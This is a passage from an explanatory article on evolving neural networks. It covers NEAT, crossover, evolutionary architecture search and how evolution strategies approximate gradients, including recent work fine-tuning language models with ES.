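If the wiring is fixed, a variant is just a list of weights. Mutation usually adds a little random noise to all the weights at once. RandOpt does the same to a pretrained model, but in evolution the noisy copies become parents of further variants.

Many researchers assumed that evolving the weights would fail in large networks. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, tried it on a network with more than four million weights. The task was playing Atari video games rather than classification, with the pixels as input and the next move as output. Their genetic algorithm had a population of about 1,000 networks. Each generation, it kept the best network unchanged and filled the other places with mutated copies of high-scoring networks, without using crossover.

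The researchers compared the genetic algorithm on 13 games with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C, and with evolution strategies. The genetic algorithm, DQN and evolution strategies each got the best score on three games, and A3C on four. A run of the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. The comparison was uneven, because the genetic algorithm trained on a billion frames of each game and DQN on only 200 million.

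Such and colleagues also tested random search, which always lost to the genetic algorithm but beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. On two games, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score after a single generation, when selection had hardly begun. The result is therefore partly due to gradient methods doing badly on some of these games. One possible reason is that a game's score can reward moves that lead away from the best strategy. Deep networks trained on labelled examples seldom get stuck like this, so the Atari results give little reason to expect that the same algorithm would rival gradient descent at classifying pictures.

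A useful by-product was a compact way to store the networks. A computer can regenerate a random mutation from its seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A list of seeds, one for the original network and one for each mutation since, is therefore enough to rebuild all four million weights, and the lists took up only thousands of bytes.

### Why crossover usually breaks a network

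Suppose a network has three hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), which respond to yellow, stripes and wings, in that order. A second network has the same units in the order wings, stripes, yellow, with their connections rearranged to match. The two networks give identical answers. But if a child network takes its first unit from one parent and its second and third from the other, it has either two yellow units and no wing unit, or two wing units and no yellow unit. Researchers call this the competing conventions problem.

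The n units in a hidden layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing how the network behaves. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each therefore has about 10⁴⁷⁴ equivalent versions, and two good networks will almost never have their units in the same order by chance.

Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, measured how much accuracy is lost when two networks' weights are averaged. They used gradient descent to train 400 networks of this size on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, from different random starting weights, and then averaged the weights of 200 pairs. The parents were about 40% accurate, but the children were 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

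They then aligned the units before averaging. They ran the same pictures through both parents, recorded every unit's output, and matched units whose outputs tended to rise and fall together. Children of the aligned parents reached 25% accuracy, which is clearly better than chance but well below either parent, probably in part because some units in one network have no counterpart in the other. Alignment worked much better on the simpler MNIST digits, where averaging the matched networks barely reduced accuracy.

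These parents were unrelated, which is the hardest case. Two networks in an evolving population usually share an ancestor, and adding noise to weights doesn't reorder the units, so crossover should do less damage to their children. Crossover is also harder in modern networks, which can contain many kinds of layers and parallel branches. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) explains that crossover between two such networks requires knowing which layers correspond and how to align what they compute.

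### Growing the wiring with NEAT

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) describes NEAT, the best-known method for evolving wiring. NEAT evolves the weights and the wiring together, without gradient descent, and deals with the matching problem by keeping records.

NEAT starts with the smallest possible networks. Every input connects directly to every output, there are no hidden units, and the weights are random. Most mutations only change weights, but two kinds add structure:

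- A new link connects two units that had no link between them, with a random weight.
- A new unit splits an existing link. NEAT switches off the old link and puts two new ones in its place. The link into the new unit has weight 1, and the link out of it has the old link's weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

Each new link gets a historical marking, which is the next number in a count that runs through the whole search, and descendants inherit the number with the link. If the same link arises independently in two networks in one generation, both copies get the same number. In crossover, NEAT lines up the parents' links by number and takes each matching link at random from either parent. If only one parent has a link, the child inherits it only if that parent has the higher score. NEAT doesn't need to work out what a unit does, because links with the same number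 began as the same link.

A new link or unit usually lowers the score until later mutations have tuned its weights. In an ordinary population, selection would remove it before then. NEAT prevents this by dividing the population into species of similar networks, using the distance

δ = U/N + 0.4·W,

where U is the number of unmatched links, W is the average difference between the weights of matching links, and N is the number of links in the larger network (or simply 1 if both have fewer than 20). Suppose two small networks share four links, one of them has two more, and the shared weights differ by 0.5 on average. Their distance is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2. This is below the usual threshold of 3, so they can belong to the same species.

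NEAT then divides each network's score by the size of its species. Each species gets a number of offspring in proportion to the sum of its networks' adjusted scores. This prevents a large species from taking over the population through size alone, and means that networks with new structure compete mostly with similar networks.

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested NEAT on two-input parity, which a network without hidden units can't compute. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, and its solutions had about two hidden units on average, though one is enough. NEAT can therefore grow the necessary structure, but it tested an average of 4,755 networks to fit four examples.

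The main tests were control tasks in which a network had to balance two poles on a moving cart. The next table shows how NEAT performed with parts missing. The averages leave out failed runs.

| Version | Networks tested, on average | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random wiring at the start | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random wiring at the start, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
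| Fixed wiring with ten hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |

Crossover saved about a third of the tests, so the historical markings made it useful. Starting with small networks saved many more, because a search with fewer weights has fewer directions to try. The best rival method, which used fixed wiring, needed 3,800 tests on this task, so NEAT had no clear lead. On a harder version, in which the network had to infer how fast the cart and poles were moving, NEAT needed 33,184 tests and the rival needed 169,466.

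The successful networks on the easier task had at most four hidden units. Building an image classifier with millions of links by adding one link at a time would be slow. HyperNEAT, a later extension of NEAT, evolves a small network that generates the connections of a much larger one from the positions of the larger network's units. Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, also uses NEAT.

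### Recognising digits with a single weight

When a search evolves wiring and weights together, it is hard to tell how much the wiring contributes. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) removed most of the weights' influence by giving every link in a network the same weight. Each network was scored with six values of this shared weight, from −2 to 2, so a high average score had to come from the wiring. Mutations inserted a unit, added a link or changed the function a unit applies to its total input. The ranking favoured networks with good scores and few links.

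The use of one shared weight began by accident. At first, every link had its own random weight, and the search made no progress. Then it suddenly seemed to work, but only because a bug had set all the weights in a network to the same random value.

The digit-recognition experiment used MNIST images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, with slanted digits straightened. The search ran for 4,096 generations with a population of 960 networks, and the final network had 1,849 connections. Its accuracy on test images depended on how its weights were set.

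| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared weight, drawn at random | 82.0% on average |
| One shared weight, chosen on the training pictures | 91.9% |
| Every weight trained separately | 94.2% |

The term "weight agnostic" is a little too strong. The best-known figure, about 92%, comes from a network with a single shared weight that was tuned. A random shared weight gives much less reliable results, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points. In the control tasks, the evolved networks failed when each link got its own random weight, mainly because the wiring relies on all the weights having the same sign.

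Still, a single number and a suitable wiring diagram did as well as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights, which reached 91.6%. That is strong evidence that wiring alone can carry much of what a classifier knows about digits. It is not a good way to get an accurate classifier, since an ordinary two-layer convolutional network reached 99.3%. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.)

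### Evolving the plan and training the weights

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, left the weights to gradient descent and evolved the architecture. Each of the 1,000 networks in the starting population had a single layer and no convolutions, so all of them were very poor classifiers. The search then repeated the following steps on 250 computers at once:

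```
pick two networks at random
remove the one with the lower accuracy on the selection set
copy the other and apply one random mutation
train the copy by gradient descent for 25,600 steps
measure its accuracy and add it to the population
```

Eight of the eleven mutations changed the network's structure. They inserted or removed a convolution, inserted a layer that passes its input on unchanged, added or removed a skip connection (a link that bypasses layers), or changed a convolution's filter size, number of channels, or stride (the distance a filter moves between positions). The other three changed the learning rate (the size of the gradient steps), reset the weights, or changed nothing and gave the network more training.

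Copies inherited their parents' trained weights wherever the layers still fitted, so selection passed on the results of all their ancestors' gradient descent as well as architectures. When every copy had to start from random weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.2%, compared with an average of 94.1% over five normal runs. Real and colleagues also tried three forms of crossover, but none improved the results.

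The best network reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which put it between two human-designed networks of the time, ResNet (93.4%) and DenseNet (96.7%). The five runs together took about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

A follow-up paper, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), got better results by giving the search less freedom. People set the overall layout in advance, a stack of repeated modules called cells, and evolution designed only two kinds of cell. Each cell combined five pairs of standard operations, such as convolutions. A mutation either replaced one operation with another from a short list or changed where an operation got its input.

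The population held 100 networks. At each step, the search drew 25 at random, mutated the best of them, and trained and scored the result. It then removed the oldest network in the population instead of the worst. Training is partly random, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score by luck. If only weak networks are removed, a lucky one can stay and be copied throughout the search. If every network is eventually removed because of its age, an architecture lasts only by being copied, and each copy is trained from scratch and has to score well again. Removing the oldest network seems a sensible precaution, and it led to significantly higher accuracy in four of five small-scale comparisons.

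One run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics processors (GPUs) in about seven days, which would have taken a single GPU more than eight years. People then enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it for longer. It reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a version with 87 million weights reached 82.8%, compared with 81.5% for the best human design in the comparison and 82.7% for a design found by reinforcement learning. A version with 469 million weights set a record of 83.9%, though much of that gain probably came from its size, because the architecture was the same.

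### How much does selection add to the search?

A search that trains thousands of networks will find some good ones even if it draws every architecture at random. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) therefore recommends running random search for as long as the method under test and notes that many papers omit this comparison.

Both of the searches above included a random control. In the 2017 experiments, choosing which networks to copy and remove at random reached only 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same hardware and running time. But this control performed only about 1/450 as many arithmetic operations as a normal run, because it mostly produced small networks whose running time went to setup rather than training. Part of the gap may come from less training. The 2018 comparison was fairer, with 20,000 networks for each method and five runs of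 each. Evolution found more accurate networks than random search. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and matched it in the end.

*Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (Liu, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller difference. Its evolved design reached 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on ImageNet. Random search came within 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, and took one hour instead of 36. When the same CIFAR-10 network was retrained, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) likewise found that random search, with early stopping of unpromising networks, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method at the time. ENAS relies on reinforcement learning, so this isn't direct evidence about evolution,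 but it shows that random search is a strong baseline.

I would expect selection to matter most when the search space is wide.

 

A search that starts from single-layer networks has to find both convolutions and depth, and few random architectures contain the right combination. In a space of well-designed cells, people have already made most of the important choices, so almost any randomly chosen architecture performs decently.

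By 2025, systems like AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve were using a language model to make edits instead of drawing mutations from a fixed list. When they edit the code that defines or trains a network, gradient descent still trains the weights, so evolution still produces the plan for a classifier rather than the finished classifier.

### Evolving a network's activity instead of its weights

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, evolved a classifier's activations instead of its weights. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce while it processes a picture. A network produces far fewer activations for a picture than it has weights, which makes the search more manageable.

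The search started with an untrained, human-designed convolutional network made of three blocks of layers. For each training picture, it held 240 candidate patterns of activity for the output of the first block. It scored each pattern by feeding it through the rest of the network and measuring the probability given to the correct label. It kept the best 20 patterns and made new ones by averaging two parents and adding noise. After 300 generations, it locked in the best pattern and moved on to the next block. In total, it tested more than 100,000 patterns for every training picture.

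Gradient descent then trained a deeper version of the network to produce the evolved patterns from the pictures. The convolutional layers received gradients only from the difference between their activity and the evolved patterns, never from the classification loss. The table compares the resulting test accuracy, in percent, with that of ordinary SGD training. Augmentation means adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures.

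| Data | SGD | Evolved targets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with augmentation | 71.8 | 69.2 |

The two results with augmentation come from a variant that had no evolved targets for the first block. With evolved targets for every block, accuracy was lower, at 90.6% and 66.5%. The trained networks also represented pictures quite differently from networks trained with SGD. Vegesna and Dahal hope that a search for varied solutions will eventually find ones that generalise better, but so far the method has only come close to SGD, and it needs a large extra search.

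Gradient descent also made the network a classifier. The search needs the correct label to score a pattern, so it can't produce a pattern for a new picture whose label is unknown. Like the table of 100 answers, the evolved patterns cover only the training examples. The network can label other pictures because gradient descent found a single set of weights that roughly reproduces all the patterns.

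## How scored random changes approximate a gradient

Selection resembles gradient descent when the random changes to a network's weights are small, because on average it moves the weights along the gradient (the slope of the score or loss for each weight). Evolution strategies (ES) use this directly by combining the scores of many random changes into an estimate of the gradient. Researchers have trained language models with billions of weights this way, using about 30 variants at a time, even though in theory the estimate becomes very poor in large networks.

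### Mutations with an adjustable size

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed ES as engineering students in Berlin in the 1960s. In an early experiment, Rechenberg put a hinged plate in a wind tunnel, changed the hinge angles at random, measured the air resistance, and kept the new shape if the resistance fell. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original method compared one parent with one offspring. This is the (1+1) EA with numbers in place of yes-or-no answers.

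Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a number can change by a little or a lot, so the search needs a rule for the size of its mutations. Over a small enough area, a smooth landscape is close to a tilted plane, where half of all directions lead up. Tiny mutations therefore succeed almost half the time but gain very little, while large ones could gain more but rarely succeed.

Rechenberg calculated the best mutation size for two idealised landscapes. Near a rounded peak in many dimensions, progress is fastest when about 27% of mutations succeed, and in a sloping corridor with steep walls, when about 18% do. His one-fifth success rule is a compromise between the two. The search makes its mutations larger if more than a fifth of recent ones were improvements, and smaller if fewer were.

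CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, also adapts the shape of the mutations. It draws each generation from a normal distribution, moves the centre towards the best variants, and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently worked, so numbers that need to change together tend to do so. The method works well for tens or hundreds of numbers, but for a million weights, the matrix describing the shape would have about half a trillion separate entries.

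### Why keeping improvements follows the gradient

Suppose a computer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of a network, and keeps the change only if the loss U does not rise. If σ is small enough, the loss is nearly linear over that distance, so only the part of the noise along the slope affects the decision. The computer keeps the half of the changes that go downhill, which move the weights an average of σ√(2/π) in that direction, and undoes the other half. The average movement per trial is therefore σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight downhill. Sideways movements average out to zero because both directions are equally likely.

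Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) worked this out in full in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. In the limit of small mutations, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇U/|∇U| + noise,

where t counts trials and ∇U is the gradient of the loss. The noise is white, meaning that it is independent from one trial to the next, and its variance is σ²/2 for each weight. Dividing by |∇U| makes the average step equally long on steep and gentle slopes.

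They also analysed a more tolerant rule from physics, which always accepts improvements and accepts a change that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU). The result is then

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∇U + noise,

with noise of variance σ². This is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus the noise. Neither result needs a population, since a single network that mutates and accepts or rejects is enough.

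Both equations are exact only as σ shrinks to zero, so Whitelam and colleagues checked them with mutations of ordinary size. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and 1,000 times by mutation. Individual mutation runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and their average stayed close to it. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging 100 mutation runs gave almost the same value for each weight as gradient descent. With the tolerant rule, single runs looked quite unlike gradient descent, but their average still approximated it. Larger mutations made the search diverge from the path of gradient descent, though it could still learn. Beyond some mutation size, it stopped learning.

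These networks are small and the task is very easy, though the proof doesn't depend on the network's design. A bigger limitation is that following the same path as gradient descent can require more computation. A mutation of d weights has a length of about σ√d, and on average only 0.4σ of that is progress, or 0.04% of the length with a million weights. Following the one-fifth rule also means using larger mutations than the theory covers, because half of all mutations succeed in the limit where the equations are exact.

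### Using every score

Modern ES doesn't choose a winner. It scores a whole cloud of variants around the current weights θ and uses all the scores to decide where to move the centre. Write f for the score, and let ε be a list of independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity that ES tries to raise is the expected score of a noisy copy,

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)].

J has a gradient even if f jumps. To see why, call the variant x = θ + σε. J is the average of f(x) over all x, weighted by a bell-shaped density centred on θ and proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Moving θ doesn't change the score of any particular x. It changes only the density at x, at a relative rate of (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

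∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ε f(θ + σε)].

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* as a special case of a formula for any smoothly adjustable distribution of variants. In practice, the computer estimates the expectation by averaging over N draws, multiplies the average by a step size α, and adds the product to θ.

For example, the threshold unit for bees and threes starts with weights (−1, −1), which score 2, and f has no useful slope there. This example uses σ = 1 and four noise draws.

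| Noise ε | Variant | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) | 3 | (4.5, −1.5) |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | (−2.5, −0.5) | 2 | (−3, 1) |
| (0, 1.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 1.5) |
| (0, −1.5) | (−1, −2.5) | 2 | (0, −3) |

The last column adds up to (1.5, −2), and dividing by four gives an estimate of (0.375, −0.5), so the weight on yellow should rise and the weight on white should fall. The exact gradient of J at this point is about (0.18, −0.18). The estimate is more than twice as long, but its direction is only 8 degrees off, which few sets of four draws would match.

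Ordinary selection would have kept (0.5, −1.5) and discarded the others. Here the worst variant is also useful, because its low score is evidence against raising the weight on white. A step with α = 1 leads to (−0.625, −1.5), which still scores 2, but J rises from 2.00 to about 2.14 because more of the surrounding variants now recognise a bee.

The four draws are two random draws and their opposites. The estimate above depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, so adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change it. With four unrelated draws, the extra 100 would be multiplied by the average of the noise, and the result could easily outweigh the real differences between scores.

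Many versions also replace the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1/2 to 1/2. The four scores above would become 1/2, 0, −1/2 and 0. This prevents one extremely high score from dominating the update, but the result is no longer an exact estimate of J's gradient. Recent work on language models mostly standardises the scores instead, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

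Standardising can make training fail when there are few variants, as Cho and Han (2026) found in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. With only two pairs, standardising their two score differences always gives the same two numbers, one positive and one negative, however small the real gap was. The search therefore takes full-sized steps even when the gap is almost no evidence. Cho and Han trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and on TREC, a task of classifying questions by type. With two pairs and standardising, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. Without standardising, it never collapsed, and it improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K.

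### What each extra weight costs

In two dimensions, a few draws can give roughly the right direction. For d weights, suppose the score is linear around θ, so it rises steadily along the gradient and stays constant perpendicular to it. Let u be the component of a noise draw ε along the gradient. The variant's score then differs from the parent's by an amount proportional to u, and ES's estimate is proportional to the average of u·ε over N draws.

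Along the gradient, this is an average of u², which is about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is an average of N products of unrelated random numbers, so its typical size is 1/√N. By Pythagoras, all these errors together have a length of about √((d − 1)/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is therefore about

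√(N/(N + d)).

For N = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the cosine is √(1,000/1,001,000), or about 0.032. The estimate is about 88 degrees from the gradient, so nearly all of each step is perpendicular to it. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 333,000 variants per step. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives a more exact version of the formula that gives almost the same value, and shows that the share of each step along the gradient falls further if the scores are noisy.

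Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measured how closely a random direction matches the gradient in *How to Guess a Gradient*. Their six-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs had seven or eight million weights. A single random direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.0003 with the gradient, about what theory predicts, and one step along it lowered the loss about a millionth as much as a step of backpropagation.

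A small cosine matters because real landscapes curve. In a linear landscape, sideways movement would be harmless and a longer step would make up for the small cosine. If the score curves downwards equally in every direction, the best step in a direction with cosine c gains c² times as much as the best gradient step. With a thousand variants and a million weights, c² is a thousandth. ES would need about a thousand such steps to match one step of gradient descent, which means scoring a million variants, or one per weight.

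### Why thirty variants can be enough

This calculation led many researchers to expect that ES would not work for large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) was the first work to use ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with several billion weights (fine-tuning adapts a model to a task after pretraining). Populations of about 30 were enough. For a population of that size and 7 billion weights, the formula gives a cosine of 0.00007. According to Dailey and colleagues, such a step moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

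A likely explanation is low effective dimension. If the score curves in only r directions, and the gradient is a combination of them, movement in the other directions is harmless and r replaces d. With r = 100, a population of 30 would achieve nearly a quarter of the gain of a full gradient step, whether the model had a million weights or 7 billion.

Some evidence for this predates the ES results. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that fine-tuning a pretrained model within a low-dimensional part of its weight space can work as well as changing all the weights freely. Gan and Isola point to a more extreme result from Morris and colleagues (2026), in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 numbers. All these models were pretrained, so the results give no reason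 to expect the same of a network with random weights.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, made 240 random changes to each at several noise levels, and scored them on three tasks. The expected gain from the best of N changes levelled off at around 30 to 40 draws for every model size. This consistency supports their view, because the search would need more draws in larger models if useful directions were rarer there. The evidence is still fairly indirect, since the best of N random numbers levels off for many distributions, and Liang and colleagues didn't measure the full range of curvatures.

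Hoy and colleagues measured how far ES moves the weights. On a flat landscape, ES would wander at random, and its expected squared distance from the start after T steps would be α²Td/N. With their settings for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.3. GRPO, which follows gradients, moved only 1.0 on the same task. The ES and GRPO changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Part of the match between prediction and measurement is automatic, because standardising the scores fixes the length of each step whatever the landscape. But the match also shows that the steps kept adding up, whereas strong curvature in most directions would have pulled the weights back.

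Training can improve a network without producing a variant better than its parent. Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and compared each generation of 30 variants with its parent. Partway through training, all 30 were usually worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened in a 60,000-weight network that learned MNIST from a random start.

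Their explanation starts from the fact that random noise in billions of dimensions always has almost the same length. Every variant therefore loses about the same amount from being so far from the parent, and subtracting the average score removes that shared loss. The remaining differences still show which directions are better. In their simplified model, the expected gain from one step is approximately

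α|g|² / √(|g|² + σ²C/2 + ρ²/σ²) − α²K/(2N),

where g is the gradient, K is the total curvature over all directions, C is the sum of the squared curvatures, and ρ is the size of fine-grained bumps in the score. If σ is too small, the bumps hide the differences between variants, and if it is too large, curvature distorts them. In the Sudoku runs, smaller noise produced more variants that beat their parent but much less progress overall.

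The population size N appears only in the last term, the penalty for moving sideways. Once N is large enough to make this penalty negligible, more variants add almost nothing. In the tests, the gain levelled off at about 30 variants. K is a sum over billions of directions but still has to be modest, so this explanation also depends on most directions being nearly flat.

The team also tried plain selection, moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 variants. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted sum. Much of ES's strength comes from averaging, which plain selection doesn't do.

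### How small the noise must be in large networks

J's gradient and f's gradient are different things, since J averages over a neighbourhood. Sarkar and colleagues proved when the difference disappears as networks grow, in the course of analysing EGGROLL, their faster version of ES. The noise in d weights has a total length of about σ√d, so with a fixed σ the variants move ever further from the parent as d increases. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, then

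|∇J(θ) − ∇f(θ)| → 0 as d → ∞.

The theorem requires the gradient of f to be continuous within some fixed distance of the current weights. Beyond that distance, f may be discontinuous, as long as neither f nor its gradient grows faster than some power of the distance. The lengths of the weight vector and the gradient must also stay bounded as d increases.

Sarkar and colleagues then used cubic polynomial scores to show what happens when σ shrinks more slowly. Quadratic terms add no error, because their effects at ε and −ε cancel. Cubic terms add an error of order σ²d. For example, the slope for one weight might increase with the squared distance of all the others from their current values. The noise moves each of the others only a little, but with a million of them, the slope that ES measures can be far from the slope at the current values. If σ is of order 1/√d, the error stays finite but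 doesn't vanish, and if σ is larger, the error can grow without limit.

The theorem is about the exact gradient of J, which would take infinitely many draws to compute. A finite population still has sampling error, so the cosine formula still applies. The theorem also doesn't explain the language model results. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001, which is more than 80 times as large. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't determine whether a particular σ is too large for a particular model. ES seems to work in this case because the landscape is much gentler than the theorem's worst cases.

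### Where the equivalence ends

Some mutations are too large for any of these approximations. Adding a link with a random weight, or a new layer, changes the network in a single step that can't be made smaller. Selection can still keep the change if it improves the score, but the difference in score doesn't estimate a slope.

The same applies to discrete encodings such as bit strings and program trees. Even a list of weights becomes discrete if the computer stores each one on a coarse grid to save memory. Cognizant, a company whose AI lab works on ES, notes that updates can then vanish or become inaccurate. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, an update of 0.03 rounds to zero. A search can avoid this by adjusting probabilities instead of the variants themselves. For each bit, it could store the probability that the bit is 1. The expected score changes smoothly with these probabilities, so the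 search could follow the gradient of the average score over many bit strings, since a single bit string has no gradient.

When the score has jumps, matching the local gradient can be useless. For the threshold unit at (−1, −1), ES with tiny noise would correctly estimate a gradient of zero. The nearest weights with a different score are about 1.2 away, so ES makes progress only if σ is large enough for some variants to reach them.

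Accuracy on a batch of questions causes a milder version of the problem, because the two variants in a pair often get the same number right, and the tie gives no information. Cho and Han estimate the chance of a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − r)),

where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy, and r is how strongly the two variants' successes on individual questions correlate. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 questions, the formula gives 0.186 and they measured 0.19. Ties become rarer with more questions, or with a score that also reflects the probability of the right answer.

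Even when ES works well, it can settle on different weights from gradient descent, because J is higher for weights whose neighbours also score well. For example, a single weight might have two good regions that are far apart: a spike 0.2 wide where the score is 1, and a plateau 4 wide where it is 0.9. The score is 0 everywhere else. With σ = 1, J is about 0.08 at the centre of the spike and 0.86 at the centre of the plateau. ES therefore moves to the plateau, whereas a search that keeps the single best variant would choose the spike if it ever hit it.

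For smooth scores and small σ, J is approximately f plus σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. That sum is negative at a peak, so sharp peaks lose the most. Joel Lehman and colleagues argued in 2018 that ES therefore differs from ordinary gradient estimates and tends to find networks that still work when their weights change a little. If σ shrinks towards zero during training, J approaches f and the plateau loses its advantage.

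## Selection and gradient descent compared in practice

One backward pass gives gradient descent a rate of change for every weight in the network, whereas scoring one variant gives a search only a single number. The backward pass takes only about twice as much arithmetic as computing the score. For an ordinary classifier with labelled examples, this advantage is more or less decisive. The two methods are much more evenly matched for language models that learn from right-or-wrong scores, and most of the recent disputes are about these models.

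### What one trial costs and returns

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count operations in a standard way in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. A forward pass, which runs a network with P weights on L tokens of text, takes about 2PL operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass takes about 4PL. A full gradient needs both passes, so it takes about 6PL operations, as many as three trials that each need only a forward pass.

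A search could get the same rates of change from trials alone by altering one weight at a time and scoring the network again. With 7 billion weights, that would take 7 billion trials and more than two billion times as much computation as the gradient. ES needs far fewer trials because a rough direction is often good enough, but each of its steps still makes less progress for the computation it uses than a step based on the exact gradient.

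This count assumes a smooth loss, which a right-or-wrong score for a finished answer doesn't provide. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that ES most often competes with, avoids this problem by having the model write several answers to each question, partly at random. It compares each answer's score with the group's average, then uses backpropagation to make the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely. GRPO's gradient is also a noisy estimate, because each answer yields only one score and every token in it gets the same credit, whether or not that token helped.

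GRPO also uses more compute per answer. By Ba and colleagues' count, it needs a forward pass through the model, another through a reference copy, and a backward pass, for a total of 8PL. ES needs only the forward pass through the model, which takes 2PL. An ES population of 32 that answers each question once therefore uses the same compute as GRPO with 8 answers per question.

The number of variants needed in evolution strategies (ES) depends partly on how much information each score contains. According to Cho and Han, one random direction per step is enough when the score reflects the probability of the right answer, but about 30 are often needed when the score only records whether the answer was right.

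### What selection can do without

Backpropagation has to keep every layer's outputs in memory until the backward pass has used them. It also has to store the gradient, and Adam, a common form of gradient descent, stores two running averages for each weight. ES needs none of this. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* adds noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the model, then regenerates the same noise from its seed and subtracts it. The extra memory is about the size of one layer, so a machine that can run a model can usually train it.

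Selection also requires little communication between machines that share the work. If every machine has the random seeds, each can regenerate the others' noise, so they only have to exchange scores. In gradient descent, machines that work on different examples have to combine their gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, these gradients take up 14 gigabytes per machine at every step without compression.

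ES can train a network in whatever number format the network runs in, including 8-bit integers, although small updates may still be lost to rounding. The score can be anything computable from the finished outputs, such as whether a program passes its tests. These properties save memory, communication and engineering effort, but they don't reduce the number of trials.

### Handwritten digits and games in 2017

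Two comparisons from 2017 shaped expectations for years. In one, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used ES to train a convolutional network with about three million weights to recognise handwritten digits. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, ES came close to SGD's performance if the population was large enough. This fits the theory, but the digits come with labels and a smooth loss, so backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of a batch with the same computation as three trials. The experiment was useful for understanding ES but gave no practical reason to use it on digits.

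Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tried ES on video games and simulated control tasks, where the score has no usable gradient. It performed about as well as the reinforcement learning methods of the time. It needed more experience of each game, but the variants could play independently, so adding machines cut the running time almost in proportion. Later accounts disagree about the population size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* gives 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. With either population size, ES seemed unworkable for networks a thousand times larger.

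### Fine-tuning whole language models

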